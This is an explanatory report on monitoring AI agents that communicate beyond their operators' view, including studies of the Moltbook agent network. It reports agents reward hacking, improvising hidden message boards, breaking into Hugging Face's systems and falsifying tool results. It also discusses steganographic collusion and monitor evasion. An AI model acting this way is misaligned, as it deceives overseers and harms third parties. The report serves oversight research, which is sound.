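# Oversight of AI agents that communicate where their operators are not watching

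## How AI agents exchange messages and what their operators can see

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, describes an agent's work as a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the result and starts again. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions and the outcomes back into text. A program that spends two days repairing a company's code is an agent in this sense, and so is an assistant that reads someone's mail and books their flights, but a chatbot that answers one question and stops is not.

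An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and answers for it. A private person who runs a personal agent is its owner. Often neither has a copy of the model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the default arrangement, in which the operator controls the agent's instructions and tools but sends every request to a model hosted by a vendor such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

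A channel is anything one agent can write to and another can read, such as a direct message or a file in a shared folder. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found none that had deliberately connected different agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. Agents working for different employees could still encounter each other in a shared document, calendar or codebase.

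### Three kinds of channel

An operator can give a team of agents a way to exchange messages. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026), a system for teams of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, uses plain text files. Each message is a file that lists its sender, recipient and status (open, in progress or resolved). The file name gives the author, the type of message and the time to the minute, so an operator who opens the folder can read the messages in order.

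Open platforms carry messages between agents with different owners. The best known is Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) counted 27,269 agents there over nine days. The platform sets the rules, and an owner normally controls only one end of a conversation.

The third kind is the unsanctioned channel, which the operator did not provide for communication. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a large one. Agents in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments meant to limit what an agent can reach) began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. The server became a message board, a channel that many agents read and write. Many of the agents there were reward hacking, or seeking a high score by means the test's designers did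 not intend. According to OpenAI, such channels often began innocently, when one agent left a note as a memory aid and another found it and realised that other agents were present.

Operators can miss their agents' messages both on their own servers and on public sites. OpenAI's agents wrote on OpenAI's own server, where staff could have read everything if they had known to look. On Moltbook, outsiders archived the posts by watching the site, while an agent's owner might never have opened it.

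### What one message leaves behind

In *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, Hylak (2026) gives the example of his roommate's agent asking Hylak's agent whether Hylak has bought dish soap recently. Suppose the two agents have different operators and the question travels over a platform.

The roommate's agent writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, and then a command that sends the question. The platform stores the text with a time and an account name. Software on Hylak's side fetches the message and passes it to his agent's model, which also reasons, looks through his orders and replies. By then the exchange may have left several kinds of record. The platform's log automatically records events and their times. Each agent's transcript records its actions and the results returned to it during the run. Each agent's chain of thought is another record, which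 its transcript may or may not include.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform's log | The platform; also outsiders, if posts are public | The text, the time and the sending account | Who is behind the account; what the receiver did next |
| Sender's transcript | The sender's operator | The task, what the agent had read before, the command that sent the message | Whether the message had any effect on the receiver |
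| Receiver's transcript | The receiver's operator | That the text arrived, and the actions that followed | What task or instruction produced the message |
| Each agent's chain of thought | The model's vendor; the operator may get all of it, a summary or nothing | The reasoning that the model wrote down about the message | Any reasoning that it did not write down |

Chocron and colleagues assume that the model's vendor keeps, for a limited time, the input and output of every call to the model, along with the account that made it. The vendor therefore holds a second copy of much of a transcript. But it sees only what passes through its own interface, so it cannot see the agent's tools running or any changes the operator's software makes to text before sending it to the model.

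Each record also has its own weaknesses. A platform's log is a poor basis for attribution, or establishing which agent, model, operator or human produced a message. Even a complete log may not show how many people are behind the accounts. On Moltbook, Zhang and colleagues found that 13.7% of the agents showed signs of coordination, such as serial names or duplicate posts, consistent with one owner running many accounts.

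Transcripts are more detailed, but they can be incomplete or contain false entries. The fullest test so far is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), in which two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research studied the OpenAI message board. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. Most lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and the investigators had to reconstruct the times of individual actions because the files did not include them. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the results their tools appeared to return. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious trials, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI wrote in its own technical report on the incident that none of the tampering it observed had affected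 the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless those graders and monitors read a different record from the one METR received.

Reid and colleagues call it well established that a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can differ from the strategy it acts on. They still rate the chain of thought among the best tools available, because the model uses it as a scratch-pad and cannot solve some tasks without writing certain steps there. They also warn that if training penalises what a monitor finds in the reasoning or the messages, the model may learn to write in ways the monitor does not detect.

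Tracing messages between agents also requires combining records. METR could trace messages on the board back to the agents that wrote and read them because a single company held both the board and the transcripts. This usually fails when the records are split between two operators. Reid and colleagues call the problem a broken attribution chain, because each organisation logs its own agents and nothing links one organisation's logs to the other's. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, Hugging Face could see an attack and OpenAI could see odd behaviour in its own systems. Chocron and colleagues point out that nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI as the responsible vendor. OpenAI's responsibility became clear only when the two companies' investigations were brought together.

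### Recorded, read, understood, acted on

Recording what AI agents do is easier than monitoring it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that AI agents, unlike human ones, can be built to document everything they do, but it finds that visibility into them is limited, partly because they work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. An earlier paper, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), listed activity logs and real-time monitoring as separate measures, but people still confuse the two. Messages can be logged without anyone reading them, understanding them, or being able to act in time.

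The agents' messages at OpenAI survived, and METR later counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. But no monitor was reading them as they were posted. A monitor is a person or program, often another model, that checks transcripts or messages for signs of trouble. OpenAI had monitoring programs for many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but did not run them on these evaluations. An internal team did notice message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not understand what it meant. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind an alert of the highest severity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

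Reid and colleagues distinguish between failures to read agents' output and failures to understand it, which need different remedies. In the first case, agents produce more than people can check, so reviewers start to trust the output, approve by reflex and lose the skill to check it well. An operator can cap each reviewer's load or send only risky actions to a human, and can plant known errors to see how many the reviewers catch. In the second case, reviewers have time and may be able to read every entry, but the decision developed across many agents and no single log contains it. Adding reviewers will not help much with this. Reid and colleagues suggest a readable summary at each handover between agents and a map of what each agent passed to which others. To test whether these work, an operator can ask reviewers to reconstruct a finished job from its records.

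METR's investigators had far too much material to read by hand, and single messages made little sense without their context. They gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. Agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that the agents they used had lied, but said they might not have noticed if those agents had.

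Agents can exchange messages too quickly for a person to intervene, even one who understands every message. The median post on Moltbook received its first comment after 16 seconds. At that pace, a reviewer is reading about what has already happened, unless the system holds important actions until someone approves them. The reviewer also needs the authority to stop an agent, which Reid and colleagues list as a separate control.

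### Why a group can be riskier than its members

A system of AI agents can be unsafe even if its operator tests every agent separately and finds nothing wrong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways this happens by the agents' objectives and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. In one experiment, one model was trained on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian rule to pull left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is long outdated, but a lack of skill hardly explains the failures, since each model followed a rule that works in its own country.

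Conflict arises between agents whose goals differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome in which at least one party could have done better without making the others worse off. Agents that use up a shared resource are in conflict by this definition, even if each serves its owner faithfully.

Collusion is undesirable cooperation in which agents work together against the interests or intentions of those they work for, or of third parties. Agents can collude without exchanging messages. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations, and Hammond and colleagues consider the evidence a strong sign that the algorithms had learned to collude. Such programs can react to each other's prices, so even a complete log of messages could contain no sign of the collusion. Colluding agents that do need to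 communicate may use steganography, which means hiding a message inside another that looks ordinary. A monitor can then read the text and still miss the hidden message. Collusion also threatens oversight directly, because many safety schemes use one model to check another and rely on the two not cooperating.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as models improve, while conflict and collusion may get worse. Communication is the standard remedy for miscoordination, which makes banning it less attractive. If agents share a goal, one can announce its plan and the others can follow, and none has a reason to lie. OpenAI trains its models to split up work and report to each other through a tool it provides, and says that communication between agents is not a problem in itself. However, it believes that this training also gave the models the habit of improvising channels.

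Hylak gives a different reason for letting agents talk to each other. He argues that one assistant with access to a person's mail, calendar, messages and medical worries is probably more dangerous than several narrow ones that ask each other for what they need. For example, an agent that acts as a therapist should have a lot of information about its user but no way to message the user's colleagues. He offers this as a hunch, without data, and using several agents would create more messages to oversee. Still, limiting what each agent can access is an old and sound security practice, and it works only if the agents can pass information to each other.

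A total ban would also be hard to carry out, because agents that can write to the same service can use it to exchange messages, whatever the service is for. OpenAI's sandboxes had access to the package server because some tasks required agents to install software. An operator who removed every such shared service could no longer run the tasks that depend on them.

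## Moltbook: how agents behave on a social network of their own

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents, on 28 January 2026. People can read everything on the site, but only agents may post, comment and vote. Most of these agents are personal assistants built with OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on its owner's computer and can use the owner's browser, command line and messaging apps. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, where other agents can vote posts up or down, comment on them and reply to comments. Votes count toward an agent's public score, called karma, and can determine which posts appear at the top of the feed.

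Moltbook is a good test of whether lightly supervised agents start working together, because nobody gave them a common job. The agents had different owners and instructions, and they could all read and answer one another. Researchers began copying the public record within days, but they disagree about what it contains. Some describe a young society with norms, while others describe a crowd of programs posting next to one another.

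### How an agent joins and takes part

OpenClaw gains new abilities from skills, which are text files of instructions, and Moltbook is one of them. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joins and uses the site. The agent registers with a single request to the site, and its owner confirms the account by email and with a post on X. Following the skill file, the agent adds Moltbook to its heartbeat, a list of tasks that OpenClaw runs through every 30 minutes by default. At each check, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it. It reads the feed and may comment or post.

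The agents download the checklist from the server each time, so whoever edits that file changes the routine of every agent that follows it, without needing the owners' approval. The agents get no reward for taking part. The instructions include the line "communities need participation to thrive", and Zerhoudi and colleagues think the agents post because language models tend to follow instructions in the text they are given. If they are right, the volume of posts is better evidence that the agents follow instructions than that they are sociable.

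Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, counted one post on Moltbook on 27 January, the day before the official launch, and about 7,400 on 30 January. By 2 February the site reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, but most never wrote anything. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed the site until 6 October, far longer than the other studies, and found that 184,909 agents had posted or commented. Nearly 124,000 of them were active in the busiest week of the launch. The number active each week later fell by more than 90%, although the site still received roughly 10,000 posts a day in the autumn.

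Even among the agents that wrote something, most were active too briefly to form relationships. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) studied 15,083 accounts over Moltbook's first twelve days. About 46% of them made exactly one post or comment, and the median time between an account's first and last actions was two and a half minutes.

### What the agents posted

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*, collected 44,411 Moltbook posts from before 1 February. Two researchers labelled a random sample of 381 by hand and settled on nine topics. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched 91.9% of their labels and then sorted the whole collection. Socialising was the most common topic, with 32.4% of posts, many of them greetings and check-ins. General opinions made up 20.3%, technology 11.8% and the agents' own identity 11.1%. Promotion and economic topics such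 as tokens made up about a tenth each, and politics 1.4%.

A single agent, Hackerclaw, skews these shares. It wrote 4,535 near-identical posts, a tenth of the whole collection, around slogans such as "AI Agents United – No more humans". It often posted less than ten seconds apart, although the site's documentation allowed one post per half hour. Only 1,496 posts in the collection are labelled "spam", so at least 3,000 of Hackerclaw's must be counted under other topics.

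The posts that drew the most outside attention were about consciousness, memory and what it is like to be an agent. Estimates of how common they were differ widely. Holtz found that 68.1% of distinct messages contained at least one word related to identity, but the word list includes "think", "feel" and "experience", which can also appear in ordinary remarks about software. Jiang and colleagues classified posts by their main subject and found that 11.1% were about identity, which is probably closer to what a reader would count. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, grouped the titles of 106,136 English posts by subject and also found a notable concentration on identity and consciousness.

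It is harder to establish who produces such claims, partly because an agent's stated interests predict almost nothing about what it posts. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,335 agents from 27 January to 28 February and tested how well their profiles matched their posts. It set a similarity threshold that only 5% of randomly paired profiles and messages would pass. Of the agents' real posts, 5.8% passed, which is hardly better than chance, as did 11.0% of their comments. An agent may therefore not need a philosophical profile to muse about its existence, and a language model on a site full of other agents may be enough. Its owner may also have requested the post, which a profile would not reveal, and people did start many of the episodes that went viral. Hackerclaw's output shows that demands on behalf of agents can look like a movement when they come from one account.

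### Whether they answered one another

Reciprocity measures how often attention goes both ways. There is a link from agent A to agent B if A has commented on something B wrote. Reciprocity is the share of these links that are returned, meaning B has also commented on something A wrote.

| Study | Period in 2026 | What counts as a link | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27 to 31 January | Comments on posts and replies to comments | 19.7% |
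| Price and colleagues | 28 January to 8 February | Comments on posts only | 1.0% |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January to 28 February | Mutual commenting between two agents | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | Interactions between two agents | 3.3% |

The highest figure is almost twenty times the lowest, and part of that gap comes from how answers were counted. On a site like Reddit, users usually answer a comment by replying directly beneath it. Price and colleagues could not see those replies, so they counted B as answering A only if B commented on one of A's own posts.

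Growth probably explains much of the rest. Holtz's network had about 6,000 agents and Price and colleagues' had about 14,000, while the two longest samples in the table each covered more than 100,000. A few accounts also posted very large numbers of comments. Figures in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) imply that three accounts wrote about a quarter of all comments up to 8 February. An account that comments on thousands of strangers' posts creates thousands of links that almost nobody returns.

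All four figures are low compared with those for people. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite 22% for Twitter and 30–60% for other online communities. The comparison is loose because the Twitter figure counts people who follow each other, and a follow takes one click and then stays in place. But only a very large correction would bring 3% up to human levels.

Thread depth is another measure of conversation. A comment on a post has depth 1, a reply to that comment depth 2, and so on. Holtz found an average comment depth of 1.07, and 93.5% of comments received no reply, whereas Reddit threads commonly reach ten levels or more once a conversation develops. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 85.6% of threads never got past depth 1. Agents appeared in only 8.6% of the threads beneath their own posts, compared with perhaps 30–40% for people posting on Reddit.

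De Marzo and colleagues found deeper discussions, but they studied larger threads, so the two results are compatible. Only 13.2% of their discussions were completely flat, and the median discussion reached depth 3. They included only threads with 25 to 99 comments and removed those that spam bots had flooded. (The flooded posts were 0.8% of the total and held about half of all stored comments.) The typical thread in *Form Without Function* had two commenters and hardly any room to become deep. Replies to replies were normal in the larger discussions, but they soon stopped. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that a thread with ten times as many comments is about twelve times as wide but only about a quarter deeper.

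Zerhoudi and colleagues tested whether comments on Moltbook had anything to do with the posts, using a program that classifies how one statement bears on another in an argument. It found no connection in 64.6% of cases, support in 34.2%, and disagreement in 0.01%. The median wait for the first comment was only 55 seconds, but that doesn't show whether the comments were related to the posts, because a language model can read a post and answer it in far less time.

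The last number looks implausibly low. Using a different model, Feng and colleagues found open hostility towards another agent in 3.6% of the comments under peaceful posts and 13.7% of those under hostile ones. Hostility and logical disagreement are different, but a site with that much hostility should have more than a trace of disagreement. The program that measured disagreement was trained on human debates and may recognise it poorly in this kind of text.

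The jump from 3.6% to 13.7% is one of the better signs that agents reacted to what they read. A post about a scam could also make each commenter hostile independently, but the agents would still have to take in the post.

### Votes and leaders

Groups of people often coordinate by following someone, so several studies looked for leaders. They first measured how concentrated upvotes were, using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 if everyone has the same amount to 1 if one party has everything. Price and colleagues found a Gini coefficient of 0.60 for posts written, 0.93 for comments written and 0.99 for upvotes received. The top 1% of accounts received 97.0% of all upvotes.

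Upvotes and karma do not show that these accounts were leaders. The most popular post in Jiang and colleagues' collection had 316,857 upvotes when only 12,684 agents had posted anything or founded a community. Silent accounts or scripts must have cast most of those votes, and the public data do not identify voters. Votes also had no visible connection to effort. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no correlation between a post's length and its upvotes (0.06), and the agent with the most karma, about 235,000 points, had written four posts.

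Arriving early did seem to matter. The first quarter of agents to post averaged 1,692 upvotes each, and the last quarter averaged 1.9. Price and colleagues point out that the latecomers had fewer days to collect upvotes, but did not correct for this.

Comments are a somewhat better guide to influence because their authors are known. Li, Li and Zhou ranked agents for each day with PageRank, which scores an agent highly if other high-scoring agents comment on it. A handful of agents stood out each day, but they changed from day to day and their number did not grow. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to name the most influential users or the most notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one drew recommendations of accounts or posts that existed, though those recommendations did not agree with each other.

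A Moltbook discussion with ten times as many comments as another has only about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit it has about ten times as many. De Marzo and colleagues tested and ruled out four possible causes of this difference, namely downvotes, the author's standing, quarrelsome content and early saturation of votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the heartbeat checklist included commenting but not upvoting. That would explain a lot about the early weeks, but it is less clear whether it explains the whole eight months, and De Marzo and colleagues treat the cause as unknown.

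### Rewards

If agents adjusted their behaviour to one another's approval, that would be a modest form of coordination. The studies disagree about whether they did.

Feng and colleagues say that agents respond to upvotes. For each agent, they found the post with the most upvotes and measured what share of the agent's posts came after it. Among agents with the highest karma, the share was around 60%, which they read as a response to success. But the share fell steadily with karma, to about 35% for agents in the middle of the ranking, so many agents wrote most of their posts before their most upvoted one. The study also doesn't compare these shares with what chance would produce. Early posts had more time to collect votes, and an agent whose most upvoted post came early will have most of its posts after it, even if upvotes don't affect its behavior.

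The study's second finding is that 71.0% of 9,214 agents wrote posts that resembled their own profiles less after their most upvoted post than before it. But the study also found that agents drifted from their profiles over time anyway. And from 9 February, token posts, which resemble no agent's profile, flooded the site. An agent that joined in after its most upvoted post would seem to have changed because of the upvotes.

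Li, Li and Zhou set up a stricter test. A program turned every post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings got similar lists and one could measure the distance between them. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent and picked out the three with the best scores and the three with the worst. If votes teach the agent anything, its next ten posts should lie closer to the best three, and further from the worst three, than the current ten do. They combined the two shifts into one number:

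$NP = \Delta_{worst} - \Delta_{best}$

Here each $\Delta$ is the change in distance from one set of ten posts to the next, and a positive result means the agent moved towards what others had liked. They then shuffled the votes at random among the ten posts and repeated the calculation. The real results centred on zero and looked almost the same as the shuffled ones.

They tested in the same way whether posts influenced the agents that commented on them. After an agent commented on a post, its next posts became no more similar to that post than to others from the same day that it had not commented on. Agents' posts also did not become more like the site's average content.

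This is the better evidence on whether votes steer what agents write about, because it has a baseline. But it covers an unusual minority, since the test needs agents with at least 20 posts, and only 1.5% of posting accounts in Price and colleagues' data had written more than ten. Many of the most prolific accounts were probably scripts, which would not learn from votes in any case. The samples also cover different periods, and Li, Li and Zhou's ends on 8 February, the day before the token flood. Both studies can be right if approval made some agents post more without changing what they posted about.

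### Norms

A norm is a pattern of behavior that members of a group expect from each other, and they object when someone breaks it. Feng and colleagues looked for both the expectation and the objections.

Researchers looked for patterns in the 189 submolts with at least 100 posts, using a program to group similar posts together. A language model then read the ten most typical posts in each group and judged whether they followed a clear convention. In 130 submolts (68.8%), at least one group did. This is weak evidence of norms, because agents that run on the same few models and follow the same checklist will produce recurring patterns without expecting anything of each other. Some of the apparent norms were also token posts, which follow a fixed format because a program has to parse them.

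The same token posts drew objections from agents. The posts belonged to mbc-20, a home-made trading system in which an agent creates units of a token by publishing a line of code. On 9 February alone, agents published 356,389 of them, 96% of everything posted that day. Some appeared in submolts that had nothing to do with cryptocurrency. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the flood across 90 such submolts, of which 305 were complaints. Complaints appeared in 21 of the 30 submolts that had received token posts and in 30 of the 60 that had not.

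Agents defending a community they do not belong to are the closest thing in these studies to a shared norm. Feng and colleagues also cite Manik and Wang, who found that posts urging other agents to act were more likely to draw replies warning against unsafe behaviour. Still, there were only 305 complaints, compared with roughly 597,000 token posts, and nothing in the data suggests that a token-posting agent stopped because another agent objected.

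### One checklist for everyone

The platform had stronger ways to control agents than complaints. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and compared the agents' behaviour before and after six changes. On 8 February the site limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and their average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. New agents still averaged 3.6 posts, slightly above the limit of three.

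The effect of the 14 February change is harder to judge. Moltbook added a line to its skill file prohibiting cryptocurrency promotion in m/general, the largest submolt, and crypto posts there fell by 83% in the following week. But token posts had peaked in the week before the change, so they might have fallen anyway. The share of crypto posts in m/general also fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%.

We can learn more about the agents from how they handled softer requests, because no server enforced those. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" when it was in a reference document, and followed it only once it became a step in the checklist. On 5 February the site shortened the interval between checks from about four hours to 30 minutes, but the more frequent visits did not make the agents more sociable. Posts increased faster than comments, and the share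 of posts that received any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%.

If thousands of agents change their behaviour within an hour, they may have persuaded one another, or they may all have downloaded the same new instruction file. On Moltbook the second explanation was often possible, and a monitor that read only the posts would have missed it. Anyone trying to detect coordination from outside could easily keep an archive of the instruction files, and it would be one of the first things to check.

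### Coordinated, or only side by side?

On this evidence, most agents on Moltbook posted without interacting much. They rarely commented back, their conversations ended after a few turns, and they had no lasting leaders. When many of them did the same thing at once, a shared instruction or incentive usually explains it, without any agreement between them.

The token flood is the best candidate for an exception. Li, Li and Zhou saw its beginnings and took them as a sign that large-scale coordination can arise quickly when there is a direct incentive. "Coordination" seems too strong a word, because although the agents adopted a common format, none needed another's help to create a token, and owners may well have told their agents to do it. A cluster of 14 accounts that promoted the cryptocurrency Nano in the same few submolts acted more like a team, but their matching names (XNO_Scout, XNO_Advocate_Bot)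 suggest that a person may have organized them.

*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) attributes the thin interaction on Moltbook to the agents having a place to talk but nothing they had to achieve by talking. The paper contrasts them with the agents in the 2026 security incidents, which faced a hard task and together reached milestones that none could reach alone. OpenAI's agents on the package server did cooperate far more closely than Moltbook's. The explanation is plausible, but the two groups also differed in many other ways. OpenAI had trained its models for teamwork, while Moltbook's agents came from many owners and mostly disappeared within minutes.

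In one episode, agents on Moltbook came close to sharing a purpose. Around 4 February, they began submitting entries to a hackathon, a programming contest, in the submolt m/usdc. Within days, posts there were receiving about 3% of comments, but Price and colleagues found no rise in reciprocity. This is a weak test of whether a shared purpose increases reciprocity, because contestants have little reason to help each other and the data leave out replies to comments.

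A proper test would give agents on such a site a job that requires several of them and count how often they finish it. None of these studies did that. They measured talk, and how much agents talk doesn't show whether they get anything done together.

Averages also don't rule out cooperation in a small group. The 3.3% reciprocity that Zerhoudi and colleagues found amounts to 18,855 pairs of agents that had answered each other, and about 2,345 threads, or about 0.5% of the total, reached depth 3 or more. Someone worried about what agents might arrange among themselves would want to read those threads and find out what the agents in them did afterwards. The posts are public, but there is no public record of what the agents did next on their owners' computers.

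## Moltbook: who was behind the posts and who could oversee them

Posts on Moltbook were not necessarily written by AI agents. Wiz, a cloud security company, examined the site in late January and reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that it accepted posts from language models, simple scripts and people imitating agents, with no way to tell them apart. Wiz also found that only about 17,000 owners were behind the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", a line that Fortune (2026) repeated.

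The average does not establish that, because most registered agents never posted and a few people who registered accounts in bulk could have produced it. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at agents with public profiles and found almost the reverse. All but eight of the 106,916 linked X accounts had exactly one agent. They concluded that Moltbook had no bot farms, but that also goes too far, since one person can open many X accounts and about 71% of the linked ones had neither a picture nor a biography. Zhang and colleagues found 2,411 copies of the same token post under 136 agent names. Nobody outside the company knows how many people ran the active accounts, and even a correct count would not show who wrote a given post.

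### What the timing of posts can show

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to answer that question from the timing of posts. Li, of Tsinghua University, reasoned that an agent left alone wakes on a fixed schedule, then every four hours or more, and so should post at a steady pace. An owner who tells the agent to post something right now breaks the rhythm. For each account, Li took the gaps between successive posts and calculated their coefficient of variation:

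$CV = \sigma / \mu$

Here $\mu$ is the average gap and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gaps. An account with an average gap of four hours and a standard deviation of 1.2 hours scores 0.3. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced, and left the rest undecided.

The study covers 55,932 accounts over the two weeks up to 10 February, but only 9,838 of them had the five posts needed for the calculation. Of these, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as undecided. In the first version of Li's paper, which used data up to 5 February and a minimum of three posts, the figures were 26.5% autonomous and 36.8% human-influenced. Human-influenced accounts are a majority only in the second version, so that result needs a closer look.

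One difficulty is that the schedule determines when an agent checks the site, and the agent may then decide not to post. Suppose it posts at each check with probability $p$, independently of what it did before. The gaps between its posts then have

$CV = \sqrt{1-p}$

An agent that posts at half of its checks scores 0.71. To count as autonomous, it would have to post at more than three-quarters of its checks. Many agents that nobody prompted would therefore fall into the undecided group.

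They could end up in the human-influenced group too. The switch from four-hourly to half-hourly checks on 5 February fell in the middle of the study period. An agent that posted at every check for five days before the change and five days after it would score 1.24 without any human involvement. The days that Li added for the second version come after the change, so this may be part of the reason why the human-influenced share rose. (Li attributes the rise to the longer period and to leaving comments out of the calculation.)

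A similar problem arises when agents run on their owners' computers. An agent that posts every half hour for eight hours, then stops because its owner has shut the laptop, scores about 2.6. Zhang and colleagues found that activity on Moltbook peaked during North American and European business hours and took this as indirect evidence that people were actively running most agents. But agents running on laptops that are off at night would produce the same pattern.

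Scripts can also post irregularly. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 busiest accounts that were still active at the end of their study and found irregular timing in 99 of them. The busiest had acted 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, so no person was typing. They set a lower threshold for irregularity than Li and counted comments as well as posts, but their result shows that irregular timing does not necessarily mean a human prompted the activity. Conversely, a script that publishes its owner's advertisement every four hours would look autonomous from its timing.

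Li's first version supported the timing method with evidence from the posts' content and the owners' profiles. Accounts with irregular timing posted more promotion and more often belonged to X users with no followers (28.5%, compared with 18.3% for the most regular accounts). In the second version, which scored the posts with a cruder keyword search, neither content nor profiles were significantly associated with timing. Li reads this as a sign that the measures capture separate kinds of human influence, but it also means that content and profiles no longer support the timing method.

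### The shutdown as a natural experiment

The main remaining support for the timing method comes from Moltbook's restart. After the security failure that Wiz reported, Moltbook went offline, for 44 hours according to Li, and reset every agent's key, the credential that lets it post. In the first six hours after the restart on 3 February, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first and that the timing method had therefore identified them correctly.

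The 36.9% matches the first version of the study. The difference is smaller, though still large, when compared with the 54.8% in the second version. A more serious problem is that the reset affected everyone. Even an agent that ran entirely on its own schedule needed its owner to reconnect it, so an early return shows that the owner was paying attention, not who wrote the posts.

Li also gives two incompatible explanations of the restart. To explain the 87.7%, Li says that autonomous agents had to wait for their owners to notice the outage. The autonomous share was then 47.9% for 3 to 6 February, up from 9.2% just before the shutdown. Li attributes this rise to autonomous agents needing no reconfiguration and resuming before people did. The 87.7% and 47.9% figures can both be right because they cover different periods.

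The dates of the outage are doubtful. The start and end times in Li's methods section are about 68 hours apart, but the introduction dates the start to 1 February, which would shorten the outage to 44 hours. The site cannot have been completely closed throughout, because Li's data include 101 comments that four accounts made on 2 February, and Price and colleagues quote a post from the same day.

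### Viral posts, four busy accounts and the decay of influence

Li traced six themes that had made headlines, including claims of consciousness, manifestos against humanity and a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. For each, Li looked up the first account to use certain keywords. None of these accounts was clearly autonomous. Three had irregular timing, one was in the undecided range, and timing could not settle the other two. Li also treats the manifestos as human-driven because they fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards. But topics go out of fashion whether or not people are pushing them, and all six themes declined, including the phrase "my human", which Li traces to the site's own instructions.

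Checks of individual cases are more convincing than Li's percentages. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. People were probably behind much of what made the site famous, but the percentages do not reliably measure how much.

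The study has stronger evidence about four accounts named EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone. Together they wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments that Li had collected by 5 February, or 32.4%, almost all of them on that day. On the 877 posts where more than one of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, although the comments arrived about 12 minutes after the post on average. Independent agents would be unlikely to comment so close together. Li infers that the accounts had a single operator, but also found that their comments were more varied than those of other accounts. This counts somewhat against a single operator, though one person could have given the accounts varied prompts.

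The 32% is a share of Li's collection, not of everything on Moltbook. By the site's own count, it had 3.86 million comments by 10 February, of which Li had retrieved 11.6%. In that larger collection, 39% of the comments had no author name, so an outsider could not link them even to an account.

Li also tried to measure how quickly a person's influence fades once agents start answering one another. In threads started by human-influenced accounts, the average length fell from 119 words in the post to 65 in the comments and 16 in the replies to comments. In threads from autonomous accounts, it went from 67 to 68 to 38. Li fitted an exponential decay with rate $\lambda$ per level of the thread, which gave a half-life ($\ln 2/\lambda$) of 0.58 levels for the human-influenced threads and 0.72 for the autonomous ones.

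These numbers measure comment length, which is weak evidence of influence. Replies are usually shorter than posts, and a five-word reply can still pass on an idea that a person planted. Text in the autonomous threads doesn't get shorter even at the first step, so a half-life describes it badly. A test of influence would start with posts that people are known to have prompted and follow particular claims down the thread.

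### What the instruction files told agents to do

Even an agent whose owner never intervened was not necessarily acting spontaneously. Moltbook's skill file suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with, ask for advice on a tricky problem or start a discussion about life as an agent. Someone who saw only the posts could easily mistake these suggested topics for an interest the agents shared. The phrase "my human" appeared in 17.2% of posts before the shutdown.

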